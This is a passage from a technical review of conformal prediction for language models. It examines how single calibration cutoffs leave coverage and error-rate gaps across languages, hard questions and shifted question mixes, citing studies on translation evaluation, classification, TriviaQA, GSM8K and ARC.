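The most detailed pooled results are about grading translations, not generated answers. In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins (2023) used COMET, a model that predicts the score a human judge would give a translation. They put a conformal interval around each predicted score and measured coverage, which is how often the human score falls inside the interval. Using data from 16 language pairs in a 2020 translation competition, they set a 90% coverage target, drew calibration examples evenly from all the pairs, and repeated the process ten times.

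The interval's width depends on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and they tried five ways of making one. These are the results with a single cutoff, averaged here by direction of translation:

| Uncertainty estimate | From English (7 pairs) | Into English (9 pairs) | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 97.1% | 86.1% | 79.3%, Tamil to English |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.4% | 85.0% | 80.9%, Tamil to English |
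| Deep ensembles | 94.9% | 88.4% | 82.5%, Polish to English |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 88.3% | 90.1% | 86.2%, English to Russian |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 92.5% | 86.0% | 78.6%, Pashto to English |

With a separate cutoff for each pair, coverage was between 87.7% and 91.7% for every pair and every estimate. The remaining deviations of about 2 points roughly indicate the noise, so the shortfalls of around 10 points are too large to be explained by noise.

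They don't follow how much text a language has, though. Pashto to English was below target with three of the estimates and above it with two. So was a pair labelled "Kn-En", probably Khmer to English. Translations into English from Polish, Russian and Chinese fell short with all five. The direction of translation mattered more, and so did the choice of estimate. With heteroscedastic regression, in which the model predicts its own error variance, every pair was within about 4 points of the target. (Zerva and Martins call direct uncertainty prediction the most balanced, but in their table it ranges from 78.6% to 97.2%.)

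They also grouped translations by quality, and coverage dropped below 50% for those that people had scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below average. Some of this gap comes from the grouping itself, which uses the same score that the interval is meant to contain, as in Braun and colleagues' simulation. The low coverage is still a problem for anyone who uses the intervals to catch poor translations. Separate cutoffs for different quality levels helped only partly, because a deployed system has to choose among them by predicted quality, and the prediction is least reliable for these translations.

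### Pooled cutoffs for classification

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, sorted news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa into seven topics. With a pooled cutoff, coverage averaged 90.2% but ranged from 77.5% for Somali, 83.7% for Tigrinya and 86.8% for Swahili to 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. Somali's 12.5-point shortfall from the 90% target is far larger than the 1.9 points by which its coverage varied across random half-and-half splits, which is also roughly the standard error for a pool of that size.

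However, Vangala and Navya tested a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences, not a language model. Their claim that the coverage gap between languages "belongs to the calibration layer, not the model" seems too strong. The calibration step is the same for any model, but the gap depends on how differently the model scores correct answers in each language. A model trained on a lot of Somali might score them more evenly.

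A test with a recent language model found smaller gaps. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, ran the same method on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, through an interface that returns a probability for each of a fixed list of options. The task, from a dataset called MASSIVE, was to pick which of 59 things a user wants from a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm. The requests were the same in 51 languages. With a pooled cutoff and a 90% target, average coverage was 91%, and 16 languages fell below 90%:

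| Language | Coverage, pooled cutoff |
|---|---|
| English | 93% |
| Amharic, Welsh, Albanian | 89% |
| Swahili | 87% |
| Javanese | 86% |
| Khmer | 84% |

Each language had only 150 requests, so the standard error is about 2.4 points. If all 51 languages had true coverage of 91% and their errors were independent, we would expect the lowest result to be around 86% by chance, and Khmer's 84% is not much lower. Two things make a real gap more likely. Every language had the same 150 requests in translation, which narrows the spread that chance can produce, and the languages that fell short include several with little text online, where we would expect lower coverage. I would not put much weight on any single figure in the table, but chance alone does not explain the pattern well.

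Yao and colleagues also ran tests on XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Coverage was below target in seven of 15 languages.

### A cutoff borrowed from English

English examples are the easiest to get, so many developers will calibrate on them alone. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) set cutoffs on 250 English examples per task, with a 90% coverage target, and applied them unchanged to twelve languages. The table shows coverage for three of the models they tested, with the average number of options per set in brackets. The middle column averages German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. The last averages Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, each of which makes up less than 0.4% of the pages in a large web crawl.

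| Model and task | English | Languages with much web text | Languages with little web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, XNLI | 92% (1.06) | 81% (1.07) | 73% (1.03) |
| Kev-4B, XNLI | 90% (1.04) | 80% (1.04) | 65% (1.07) |
| GPT-6 Luna, XNLI | 93% (1.46) | 86% (1.52) | 85% (1.67) |
| Jev, MASSIVE | 94% (1.86) | 93% (2.00) | 88% (2.38) |
| Kev-4B, MASSIVE | 94% (2.51) | 91% (2.76) | 80% (3.76) |
| GPT-6 Luna, MASSIVE | 90% (2.07) | 89% (2.12) | 86% (2.41) |

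A cutoff calibrated on 250 examples can easily put coverage 2 points off target, but not 20. Coverage on XNLI was also low again on fresh questions, at 65% to 75% for the languages with little web text.

On XNLI, Jev's sets still contained about one option in Urdu or Swahili, as in English, although that option was wrong much more often. The model's confidence had not fallen with its accuracy. On MASSIVE, the sets grew as the languages got harder, and the extra options made up for much of the lost accuracy.

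Translation may also have made some XNLI questions less clear, and their labels carry over from the English originals. However, the instructions and options were always in English. When Šuppa and Kopčan machine-translated these too, XNLI scores fell further, mostly in languages with little web text, so models might score lower with a fully translated interface than the table suggests.

Selective answering showed the same split between tasks. Šuppa and Kopčan chose thresholds at which no more than 5% of the answers given to English calibration questions were wrong. On XNLI, the error rate among answered questions in German and French was 7.8% to 12.4%, so the excess errors are not confined to low-resource languages. On MASSIVE, the error rate mostly stayed near 5%, but the models answered fewer requests. Jev answered 47% of the English requests and 11% of the Swahili ones.

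None of this violates a conformal guarantee. It also probably exaggerates the gap that a pooled cutoff would leave, since adding harder languages to the calibration set loosens the cutoff for every language. But for any language outside the pool, even a pooled cutoff was calibrated on other languages. Vangala and Navya applied one to tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages absent from their training and calibration data for that task. Coverage was 77.5% for Oromo and 81.2% for Tigrinya. When the system was confident enough to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral by itself, it was right 34% and 38% of the time, respectively, about as often as a random guess.

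### A cutoff for each language

Using a separate cutoff for each language brought coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% for every language in Vangala and Navya's news test. Their system labels an article only if the answer set contains exactly one topic and otherwise sends it to a person. For Somali, the share sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%, while the accuracy of the automatic labels rose from 79.5% to 94.4%. Across all the languages, the share sent to a person rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%. In another test, on tweets, where the model was much less accurate, the overall share fell by one percentage point, but people still had to read more than 80% of the Amharic and Xitsonga tweets.

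With GPT-6 Luna, separate cutoffs for each language made the service less equal in one respect. The share of Swahili requests with a single-option set fell from 27% to 7%, while the English share rose from 53% to 56%. Part of this change is an artefact of the interface, which rounds probabilities to two decimals. In most languages, the separate cutoff let in every option with a probability of at least 0.01, so a set had one option only if the other 58 all rounded to zero. With a different score, English's lead over the language with the lowest share grew from 30 points to 35, instead of from 30 to 51.

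*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* also calibrated each language separately. At a 90% coverage target, Jais's prediction sets in Arabic contained 89% of the answer options on average. Randomly chosen sets would need to contain 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so Jais's sets gave almost no information about the correct answer.

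Calibration requires few labelled examples. Vangala and Navya found that 20 gave the right coverage on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and 200 reduced that to 2 points. But the examples must resemble what users will send. When Vangala and Navya calibrated on the tweets officially released for development and tested on those released for testing, coverage for Moroccan Arabic was 79.8%, even though it had its own cutoff. When they randomly reshuffled the same tweets, coverage was 90%.

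### Ninety-nine per cent coverage from nearly the whole vocabulary

Translation also provides an extreme case of coverage bought with set size. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, looked at sets of tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds its text. At each step, the set should contain the next token of a reference translation. With a 90% target and the smaller of two translation models, they found:

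| Method | German to English: coverage | Share of vocabulary in set | Japanese to English: coverage | Share of vocabulary in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling (no conformal step) | 92% | 48% | 93% | 54% |
| Conformal nucleus sampling | 99.5% | 94% | 99.5% | 96% |
| Nearest-neighbour method | 83% | 17% | 85% | 18% |

Conformal nucleus sampling, an earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues, has the best coverage, but its sets of likely next words contain nearly the entire vocabulary. Ulmer and colleagues' method calibrates on the most similar past situations and produces far smaller sets, but its coverage falls 5 to 7 points below the target. Its guarantee allows for such a shortfall because each token depends on the ones before it, which violates exchangeability, but nobody can calculate the size of the shortfall in advance.

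Coverage was also low for sets of some sizes, despite being high overall. For conformal nucleus sampling, the worst of 75 size bands had 33% coverage in German and 14% in Japanese, although some bands may contain very few tokens. All three methods produced German translations of almost identical measured quality, so token coverage is little help in judging whether a translation is good. German and Japanese both have plenty of text online, so the experiment can't show how the methods perform for languages that don't.

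### What lower accuracy and confidence imply

There is very little direct evidence on low-resource languages. No published study appears to report coverage by language for claim filtering, free-form answers, or a translated version of MMLU with a pooled cutoff. The results above for a pooled cutoff on a language model's answers come from one model and two tasks, with 150 or 300 questions per language.

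Much more is known about accuracy and confidence. In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 MASSIVE requests in each of 51 languages to three models. When a model got a request right in both English and another language, its confidence was 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to be at least 0.9 in English. Across all requests, right or wrong, GPT-6 Luna reached that level on 59% in English and 27% in Javanese.

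These numbers don't establish a coverage gap, because a model that is unsure in Javanese may return larger sets instead. Of the ten languages with the lowest pooled coverage for GPT-6 Luna, only five were among the ten in which it was least often confident. Lower accuracy must lead to either larger sets or more misses, and Šuppa and Kopčan's two tasks show that either can happen with the same model.

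Poor calibration is a better warning sign, provided the model is overconfident. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) credits Ahuja and colleagues with first showing, in 2022, that multilingual models are poorly calibrated, especially in low-resource languages such as Swahili. Yao and colleagues cite later evidence that training a model to follow instructions in high-resource languages increases its confidence in low-resource ones without improving its accuracy as much. That would produce the confident errors that get past a cutoff.

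For claim filtering, even the direction of the coverage gap is hard to predict, because it depends on whether a model's false claims in a language such as Somali recur across samples or vary. The gap would also be hard to measure, because an automated checker would need to read the language well and find sources that cover the subject.

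## Hard trivia and mathematics questions

Hard questions, like languages in which a model is less accurate, must lead to larger answer sets or more misses. Ye and colleagues, whose simulation had 57% coverage in its worst band, ran the most detailed test of difficulty. They applied the same method to Llama 3 8B's answers on two sets of real questions, the short-answer trivia questions of TriviaQA and the school-level math word problems of GSM8K. The model dates from 2024 and GSM8K is easy for current models, so the results are better evidence of how a single cutoff fails than of how often it fails today.

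### Scoring a question by its best correct answer

The model samples up to 20 answers to each question, although the main GSM8K results use only the first five. As in the simulation, the answer set contains every sampled answer whose verifier loss, a number between 0 and 1, is at or below the cutoff. For mathematics, the verifier is a 72-billion-parameter model, much larger than Llama 3 8B.

Calibration scores each question by the lowest loss among its *correct* answers. Suppose five answers have losses of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and only the second and third are correct. The question's score is 0.25. A cutoff of 0.20 keeps only the first answer, which is wrong, so the set fails. Any cutoff of 0.25 or higher succeeds, however many wrong answers it also keeps.

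For GSM8K, the groups are the five bands of average loss described earlier. For TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues separated hard questions from the rest. They ranked each question twice, by how much its sampled answers disagreed and by the highest loss among those answers, and took the higher rank. A question counted as hard if that rank placed it in the top 7.5% relative to the calibration questions.

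### Coverage with a single cutoff

| Test | Target | Overall coverage | Worst-group coverage | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 80% | 79.6% | 18.5% | 3.7 |

Sets can average less than one answer because some are empty. In a test on image captions, coverage in the worst group was 85.2%, against a target of 97%.

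On TriviaQA, the group with the worst coverage, 65%, must be the hard questions, because overall coverage could not reach 80% if the other 92.5% of questions had only 65%. The hard group is so small that about 81% coverage on the remaining questions offsets its 15-point shortfall. Ye and colleagues tried six targets from 55% to 80%, and at each the hard questions failed 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the target allows.

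The gap is much larger on GSM8K. When average coverage is 90%, coverage for a group with a fifth of the questions can be as low as 50%. The worst group came close to that, at 56.4%, and accounted for about nine in ten of all failures.

The published percentages are consistent with 660 test questions per random split, or 132 per group. With groups of that size, the lowest of five would fall only about 2 points below a 95% target by chance, so chance can't explain a 15-point shortfall. But the shortfall varies widely between splits. At the 95% target, the standard deviation across splits was 1.4 points for overall coverage and 6.5 points for the worst group, as we would expect if small changes in the cutoff affect almost only the hardest fifth of questions. A developer who calibrates once could easily get 73% or 86% coverage in that group.

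### One answer did better than nearly five

Ye and colleagues' simplest comparison has no cutoff on the loss at all. It returns the same number of top answers to every question and uses the calibration set only to choose that number. (The top answers are presumably the verifier's favourites, since coverage changed slightly when there were 20 samples to choose from instead of five.)

On GSM8K, one answer was enough at every target from 70% to 95%. It was correct for 96.4% of all questions and 86.5% of those in the worst group. With a 95% target, the single cutoff returned an average of 4.7 of the five answers and did worse on both measures.

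The verifier was good at ranking the answers to one question, but a single cutoff also requires its losses to be comparable across questions. On an easy problem, all five answers tend to have low losses, so the set keeps them all even though one would be enough. The set can end up empty on a hard problem, where even a correct answer may have a high loss.

The choice of coverage target makes this worse. When one answer per question is correct 96% of the time, a single cutoff can lower coverage to 90% only by discarding correct answers. It first discards those the verifier rates worst, which are mostly in the hardest group because of how the groups are defined. With a 70% target, coverage in the worst group fell to 10%. The verifier's first choice was correct for more than 86% of the same group, so the 10% figure greatly understates Llama's reliability on hard arithmetic.

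The 95% target is the fairest of these tests because it is close to what the system can do, and the 15-point shortfall there is real. On TriviaQA, the top-answer rule also beat the single cutoff on hard questions, though by less. At the 70% target, it covered 55.9% of them with one answer per question, compared with 49.3% for the single cutoff. At the 80% target, it covered 69.7%, compared with 65.1%, but returned somewhat more answers.

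### A cutoff that depends on difficulty

Ye and colleagues' own method fits the cutoff to the difficulty measure, using the approach of Gibbs and colleagues. Hard questions get a looser cutoff and easy ones a stricter cutoff. It comes in two main versions. One returns the full set. The other shortens the set by dropping every answer that the model sampled after the best-rated one. The table shows worst-group coverage, with the average number of answers per set in brackets:

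| Test and target | Single cutoff | Fitted cutoff, full set | Fitted cutoff, shortened set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 80% | 65.1% (1.43) | 76.3% (1.69) | 65.4% (1.21) |
| TriviaQA, 70% | 49.3% (0.90) | 68.9% (0.97) | 62.8% (0.88) |
| GSM8K, 95% | 79.9% (4.73) | 88.9% (4.08) | 88.5% (2.35) |
| GSM8K, 90% | 56.4% (4.36) | 86.4% (2.23) | 86.4% (1.49) |

Shortening the answer set loses a correct answer whenever the verifier's top-scoring answer is wrong and the correct one came later. The conformal guarantee applies only to the full set. On TriviaQA, with a coverage target of 80%, shortening reduced overall coverage to 76.2% and removed nearly all the benefit for hard questions.

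On GSM8K, the fitted cutoff removed most of the coverage gap and made the sets smaller, because it stopped returning five answers to easy problems. At the 95% target, coverage for the worst group was still more than 6 points too low, and only about 2 points higher than with the verifier's top answer alone.

Most of the improvement came from letting the cutoff vary, not from the exact conformal correction. A version fitted the same way without the correction had worst-group coverage of 88.5% on GSM8K, against a 95% target, and 76.3% on TriviaQA, against an 80% target. The correction mattered more in the simulation, where it raised worst-group coverage from 84.3% to 88.7%.

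The 76.3% coverage of hard TriviaQA questions at the 80% target looks odd. At the 75% and 70% targets, the full sets' coverage of hard questions was within about a point of the target. At 80% it was nearly 4 points short, and a third version, with an added safety margin, also reached exactly 76.3%. If the cutoff were the problem, the added margin should have raised coverage.

### When no sampled answer is correct

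The most likely explanation is that the sets for hard questions already contained every answer the model had sampled. For about 24% of those questions, none of the sampled answers was correct. A cutoff can only select from sampled answers, so no cutoff could have met the 80% target for this group.

In standard conformal prediction, an infinite cutoff returns every possible answer and so always includes the correct one, but when answers are sampled, it returns only the samples, which may all be wrong. In Ye and colleagues' simulation, a question with no correct sample gets a score of 1, the worst possible loss. With a cutoff of 1, the question then counts as covered even though the set contains no correct answer.

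Suppose each sample is correct with probability q, independently of the others. All M samples are wrong with probability (1 − q)^M, so the highest possible coverage for that question is

1 − (1 − q)^M.

| Success rate per sample | Ceiling, 5 samples | Ceiling, 20 samples | Ceiling, 100 samples | Samples needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | 22 |
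| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 230 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

A group's ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings, which can be far below the ceiling calculated from its average success rate. For example, if the model has a 30% success rate on four fifths of a group's questions and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is 24%. With 20 samples, the formula gives a ceiling of 99.6% for that average, but the true ceiling is just under 80%.

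Real questions behave like that group. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, counted how often Llama 3.1 models failed to produce any acceptable answer to a TriviaQA question:

| Model | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The smaller model's failure rate fell from 17.8% with five samples to 10.7% with 20. If every question had the same success rate, it would have fallen to 0.1%, so there must be many questions that the model almost never gets right. With 20 samples, the model can't meet a 90% target on average, let alone on the harder questions.

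### Missing answers and discarded answers

Hu and colleagues split the total failure rate into two parts. If f is the share of questions with no correct sample, and s is the share of the remaining questions on which the cutoff discards every correct answer, then

failure rate = f + s × (1 − f).

For the larger model above, f is 4.5%. A 90% target therefore leaves room for s to be at most 5.8%.

The same split roughly applies to the hard TriviaQA questions in Ye and colleagues' test. With a single cutoff and an 80% target, about 35% of these questions failed. If 24% had no correct sample, the cutoff caused the other 11 points of failures, and a better cutoff could fix only those.

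On GSM8K, by contrast, the single cutoff caused most of the failures on the hardest questions. At the 90% target, it covered only 56.4% of this worst group. The fitted cutoff covered 88.9%, so at least that share of the questions had a correct answer among the five samples. The single cutoff had therefore discarded correct answers in at least 32 of the 44 percentage points it failed to cover. Drawing 20 samples instead of five did not help. Worst-group coverage went from 56.4% to 55.8%, while the average set grew from 4.4 answers to 16.8.

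*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports a similar split for the same model and benchmark. With up to 10,000 samples per problem, the chance that at least one was correct reached 1.00 to two decimals. Accuracy from choosing the most common answer levelled off at 87%, because the correct answer was sometimes sampled but wasn't the most common.

On obscure facts, missing answers dominate. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question, ten to each of five rewordings, and grouped the answers by meaning. Each dataset had its own cutoff and a 90% target. For Qwen3-8B the results were:

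| Dataset | Questions with a matching sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81% | 81% |
| PopQA, with many little-known subjects | 53% | 53% |
| SimpleQA, written to be hard for language models | 37% | 37% |

The two columns are equal because the method returned a correct answer whenever the samples contained one, and it missed only the questions where they didn't. The sets averaged fewer than two distinct answers, so the 50 samples mostly repeated the same few answers. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, produced a matching answer for 57% of the PopQA questions and 37% of the SimpleQA questions. Each test set had only 90 to 150 questions, so the standard error is about 4 points, but the shortfalls on PopQA and SimpleQA are far larger.

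These results don't depend on how any verifier measures difficulty. They also show that per-group calibration can't help here, since SimpleQA had its own cutoff and still missed its target by 53 points.

### Promising only what the samples allow

A developer can at least find out in advance which targets are out of reach. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, propose the following procedure:

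1. Sample a fixed number of answers to each of n calibration questions.
2. Count the questions for which no sample is acceptable and divide by n + 1. This is the minimum risk level.
3. If the allowed error rate α is below this level, don't offer the guarantee.
4. Otherwise, choose the strictest cutoff at which n/(n+1) × L + 1/(n+1) ≤ α, where L is the share of calibration sets that miss.

Step 4 is the rule that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use for selective answering, applied to sets. If 120 of 1,000 calibration questions have no acceptable sample, the minimum risk level is 120/1,001, or 12.0%. A 90% guarantee is impossible and an 85% one is fine. (Close to the boundary, step 4 is slightly stricter than step 3, since it needs α to be at least 121/1,001.)

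The procedure keeps questions in the calibration set even when none of their samples is acceptable, which avoids the bias Wang and colleagues criticised in earlier methods.

Li and colleagues tested it with five models on six datasets, including medical and financial questions, with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically missed the target when the allowed error rate was below the minimum risk level, and met the target or came close when the rate was above it. More samples lowered the minimum, but by less and less. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) states the same condition for guarantees that rest on sampled answers.

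But the minimum risk level is also an average, so it can hide a hard group just as marginal coverage does. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the model produces no acceptable answer to 3% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones. The overall minimum is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 48% = 12%, so an 85% guarantee passes the check, even though coverage on hard questions can't exceed 52%. Li and colleagues compute one minimum for each dataset. The same method could be used to compute one for each group with enough labelled questions, which would show which shortfalls a better cutoff could fix.

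The minimum also depends on what counts as acceptable. Hu and colleagues tried several thresholds for how similar an answer must be to the reference answer. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama and five samples, 1.1% of TriviaQA questions had no acceptable answer at the most lenient threshold, and 13.5% had none at the strictest. A developer who can't achieve a 90% guarantee can therefore choose a more lenient threshold and achieve it without improving the model's answers to hard questions.

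Another approach is to separate out the questions that the system can't cover. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would include a match. Averaged over the tests in which the classifier was usable, coverage was 74% among the questions it selected, up from 65% among all questions but still well below the 90% target.

Azizi also tried adding an abstention label to the set when a detector predicted, from the sampled answers, that none was correct. The set then counts as a success if it contains the correct answer, or if it has the label and no sampled answer was correct. By this measure, coverage was 92%. The label appeared on 46% of the sets, but in 43% of those cases at least one sampled answer was correct. The 92% therefore includes many questions to which the user gets no correct answer, and Azizi recommends reporting ordinary coverage next to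 it. The method in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) also abstains when it can't produce a valid set. The paper reports the abstention rate along with the share of all questions that get a set containing an acceptable answer, which abstaining can't raise.

### Difficulty according to whom?

On GSM8K, the same losses define the difficulty groups and the cutoff, so a coverage gap was likely. The TriviaQA grouping is a little more independent because it also uses disagreement between samples, but it has only two groups, and one contains 92.5% of the questions. Coverage of moderately hard questions could therefore be well below the target without affecting the reported worst-group coverage.

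The fitted cutoff for TriviaQA also uses the same definition of hardness as the test, and Ye and colleagues chose it as the best of several they tried. At the 70% target, a shortened-set version that used only how much the answers disagreed had 45.1% coverage on hard questions, compared with 49.3% for the single cutoff. The gain from a difficulty-dependent cutoff therefore relies on measuring difficulty correctly, and real users won't be sorted by the developer's measure.

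One way to check for circularity is to take the difficulty score from a different model, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did in a test where the mix of science questions shifted towards harder ones. For Qwen, a single cutoff exceeded its error limit in 47% of trials when difficulty came from Qwen's own scores and in 31% when it came from the other model's, so the circularity explains only part of the problem.

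Human difficulty ratings would be better still, but no published study appears to break down conformal coverage by them for either trivia or mathematics. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, would allow such a test. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study a related guarantee, a limit on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The paper's system translates sampled answers into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and looks for one it can prove.

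When a 7-billion-parameter model did the translation, the system proved an answer for only 28% of the problems. The proved answer was correct 96% of the time when the proofs covered most of the sampled answers, but only 20% of the time when they covered few. A proved answer can be wrong because the Lean statement may not match the original problem, and a manual audit found that only about 43% of the proofs were faithful to it. The high-coverage and low-coverage groups again reflect how the system behaved rather than how hard people judged the problems to be.

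Human difficulty ratings do not always match what models find hard. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions about Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. Grouping questions by those labels might show no coverage gap even if the cutoff failed on questions the models find hard.

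Some evidence suggests that the same questions are hard for different models. Azizi trained classifiers to predict which questions one model could cover, then applied them to another model. The average AUC was 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two models matched on whether a question was coverable 81% of the time, against about 50% by chance. However, Azizi trained and tested the classifiers on the same questions, which came from six datasets of very different difficulty. A classifier could do well by detecting that a question came from SimpleQA, even if it couldn't separate the harder SimpleQA questions from the easier ones.

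## Answering or abstaining when questions get harder

A system can decline a hard question that it can't answer correctly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit wrong answers as a share of all questions. Limiting them as a share of answered questions is a stricter guarantee.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a classifier abstain can raise its average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. A limit on the error rate among answered questions can fail in the same two ways as a coverage target. The error rate on hard questions may exceed the limit while the average stays within it, or the average may exceed the limit because the mix of questions has become harder.

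*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, by Salem, Pontes and colleagues, has data on both failures. They tested three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on the 1,172 multiple-choice science questions in ARC Challenge.

### A cutoff with a safety margin

The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to its chosen option. Salem and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the error rate among answered questions and wanted 95% confidence of staying within it. Their rule for a single cutoff works as follows:

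1. Take 100 candidate cutoffs, spread evenly over the calibration scores.
2. For each one, count the calibration questions that the system would answer and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate still compatible with those counts at 95% confidence.
4. Use the most permissive cutoff whose bound is at most 10%. If none passes, abstain on everything.

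The bound leaves a safety margin that shrinks as the number of answers grows:

| Answered calibration questions | Most errors allowed | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | no cutoff passes | – |
| 29 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 500 | 38 | 7.6% |

This is why Llama answered none of the test questions when it had only 25 ARC questions for calibration. It answered 56% with 100 calibration questions and 70% with 500.

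To test the rule, Salem and colleagues split the questions in half at random 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other:

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Participation | Average error rate among answers | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 85% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 70% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29% | 5.4% | 9% |

At 95% confidence, no more than 5% of splits should exceed the limit. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to small calibration sets, but the bound already accounts for sample size. Much of the excess probably arises because the guarantee covers a cutoff's true error rate, while each split measures the rate on a few hundred test answers, where it can be higher by chance. With about 500 answers in each half, even a cutoff fixed in advance could pass the check and then exceed 10% on the test half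 in up to about 9% of splits.

Searching over 100 cutoffs adds to the problem because each cutoff tried is another chance for one to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same kind of bound but divide the permitted chance of failure among the cutoffs they try. *Learn then Test* (2021) also treats choosing a cutoff as a multiple-testing problem.

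Guarantees that hold only on average over calibration sets have a similar weakness. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample for a related rule, which chooses the most permissive cutoff that passes. Loosening the cutoff can lower the error rate among answers as well as raise it, so the rule may choose a cutoff because of a lucky run of correct answers. In the counterexample, the true error rate exceeds the target even though the mix of questions never changes.

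### When half the questions are hard

Salem and colleagues then sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, using the deployed model's own confidence score. They calibrated on equal shares of each and tested on a mix with 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions. They also repeated the test with difficulty taken from a different model's score. The table shows how often the error rate went above 10%:

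| Model | Single cutoff, own difficulty score | Separate cutoffs, own difficulty score | Single cutoff, other model's score | Separate cutoffs, other model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Qwen's average error rate in that test was 9.9%, still just within the limit. The harder mix of questions had used up the safety margin, so ordinary variation between splits pushed 47% of them over. Llama's average was 8.6% and Gemma's was 5.1%.

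*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) reports almost the same pair of numbers without a harder test mix. Its rule targets an average error rate of 10%, with no margin for an unlucky split. On 13,859 items that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts, the error rate among accepted items averaged 9.6% and exceeded 10% in 47.5% of splits. This kind of violation rate mostly reflects how close the average is to the limit. A 47% violation rate is a clear failure for a system that promised 95% confidence, but the typical user of Qwen would have seen about three more errors per hundred answers than before.

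Gemma's results depended on which model's score defined difficulty. Gemma answered only 29% of the questions in the first test, so most of its answers probably came from the third that its own score ranked easiest. Adding questions that its score ranked as hard changed little, because Gemma abstained on them. When Qwen's score defined difficulty, the added questions included some that Gemma answered confidently but incorrectly, and violations rose to 39%.

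### The error rate on hard questions

Salem and colleagues define a violation as an error rate above 10% over the whole test mix, so the 47% figure shows that the average error rate exceeded this limit when the mix changed. It doesn't directly measure errors on the hard questions, although their introduction describes it as a failure within groups.

Their main tables also include a "worst-group excess risk", but it can't cover the difficulty groups. When Qwen answers everything, its overall error rate is 12.6% and its worst-group excess is 2.6 points, exactly the amount by which the overall rate exceeds the limit. The same is true of Llama (17.6% and 7.6 points) and Gemma (22.3% and 12.3 points). If the difficulty groups were included, the worst-group excess would be larger, because hard questions surely have a higher error rate than the average question. ARC has only one subject label, "science",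 and the baselines' worst group appears to be the entire test set.

A later comparison in the same paper reports error rates by difficulty group. With the single cutoff, the error rate in the worst group exceeded the 10% limit in 70% to 96% of splits, depending on the model and the mix. That range includes tests in which the calibration and test mixes matched. The overall error rate exceeded the limit in about one split in ten.

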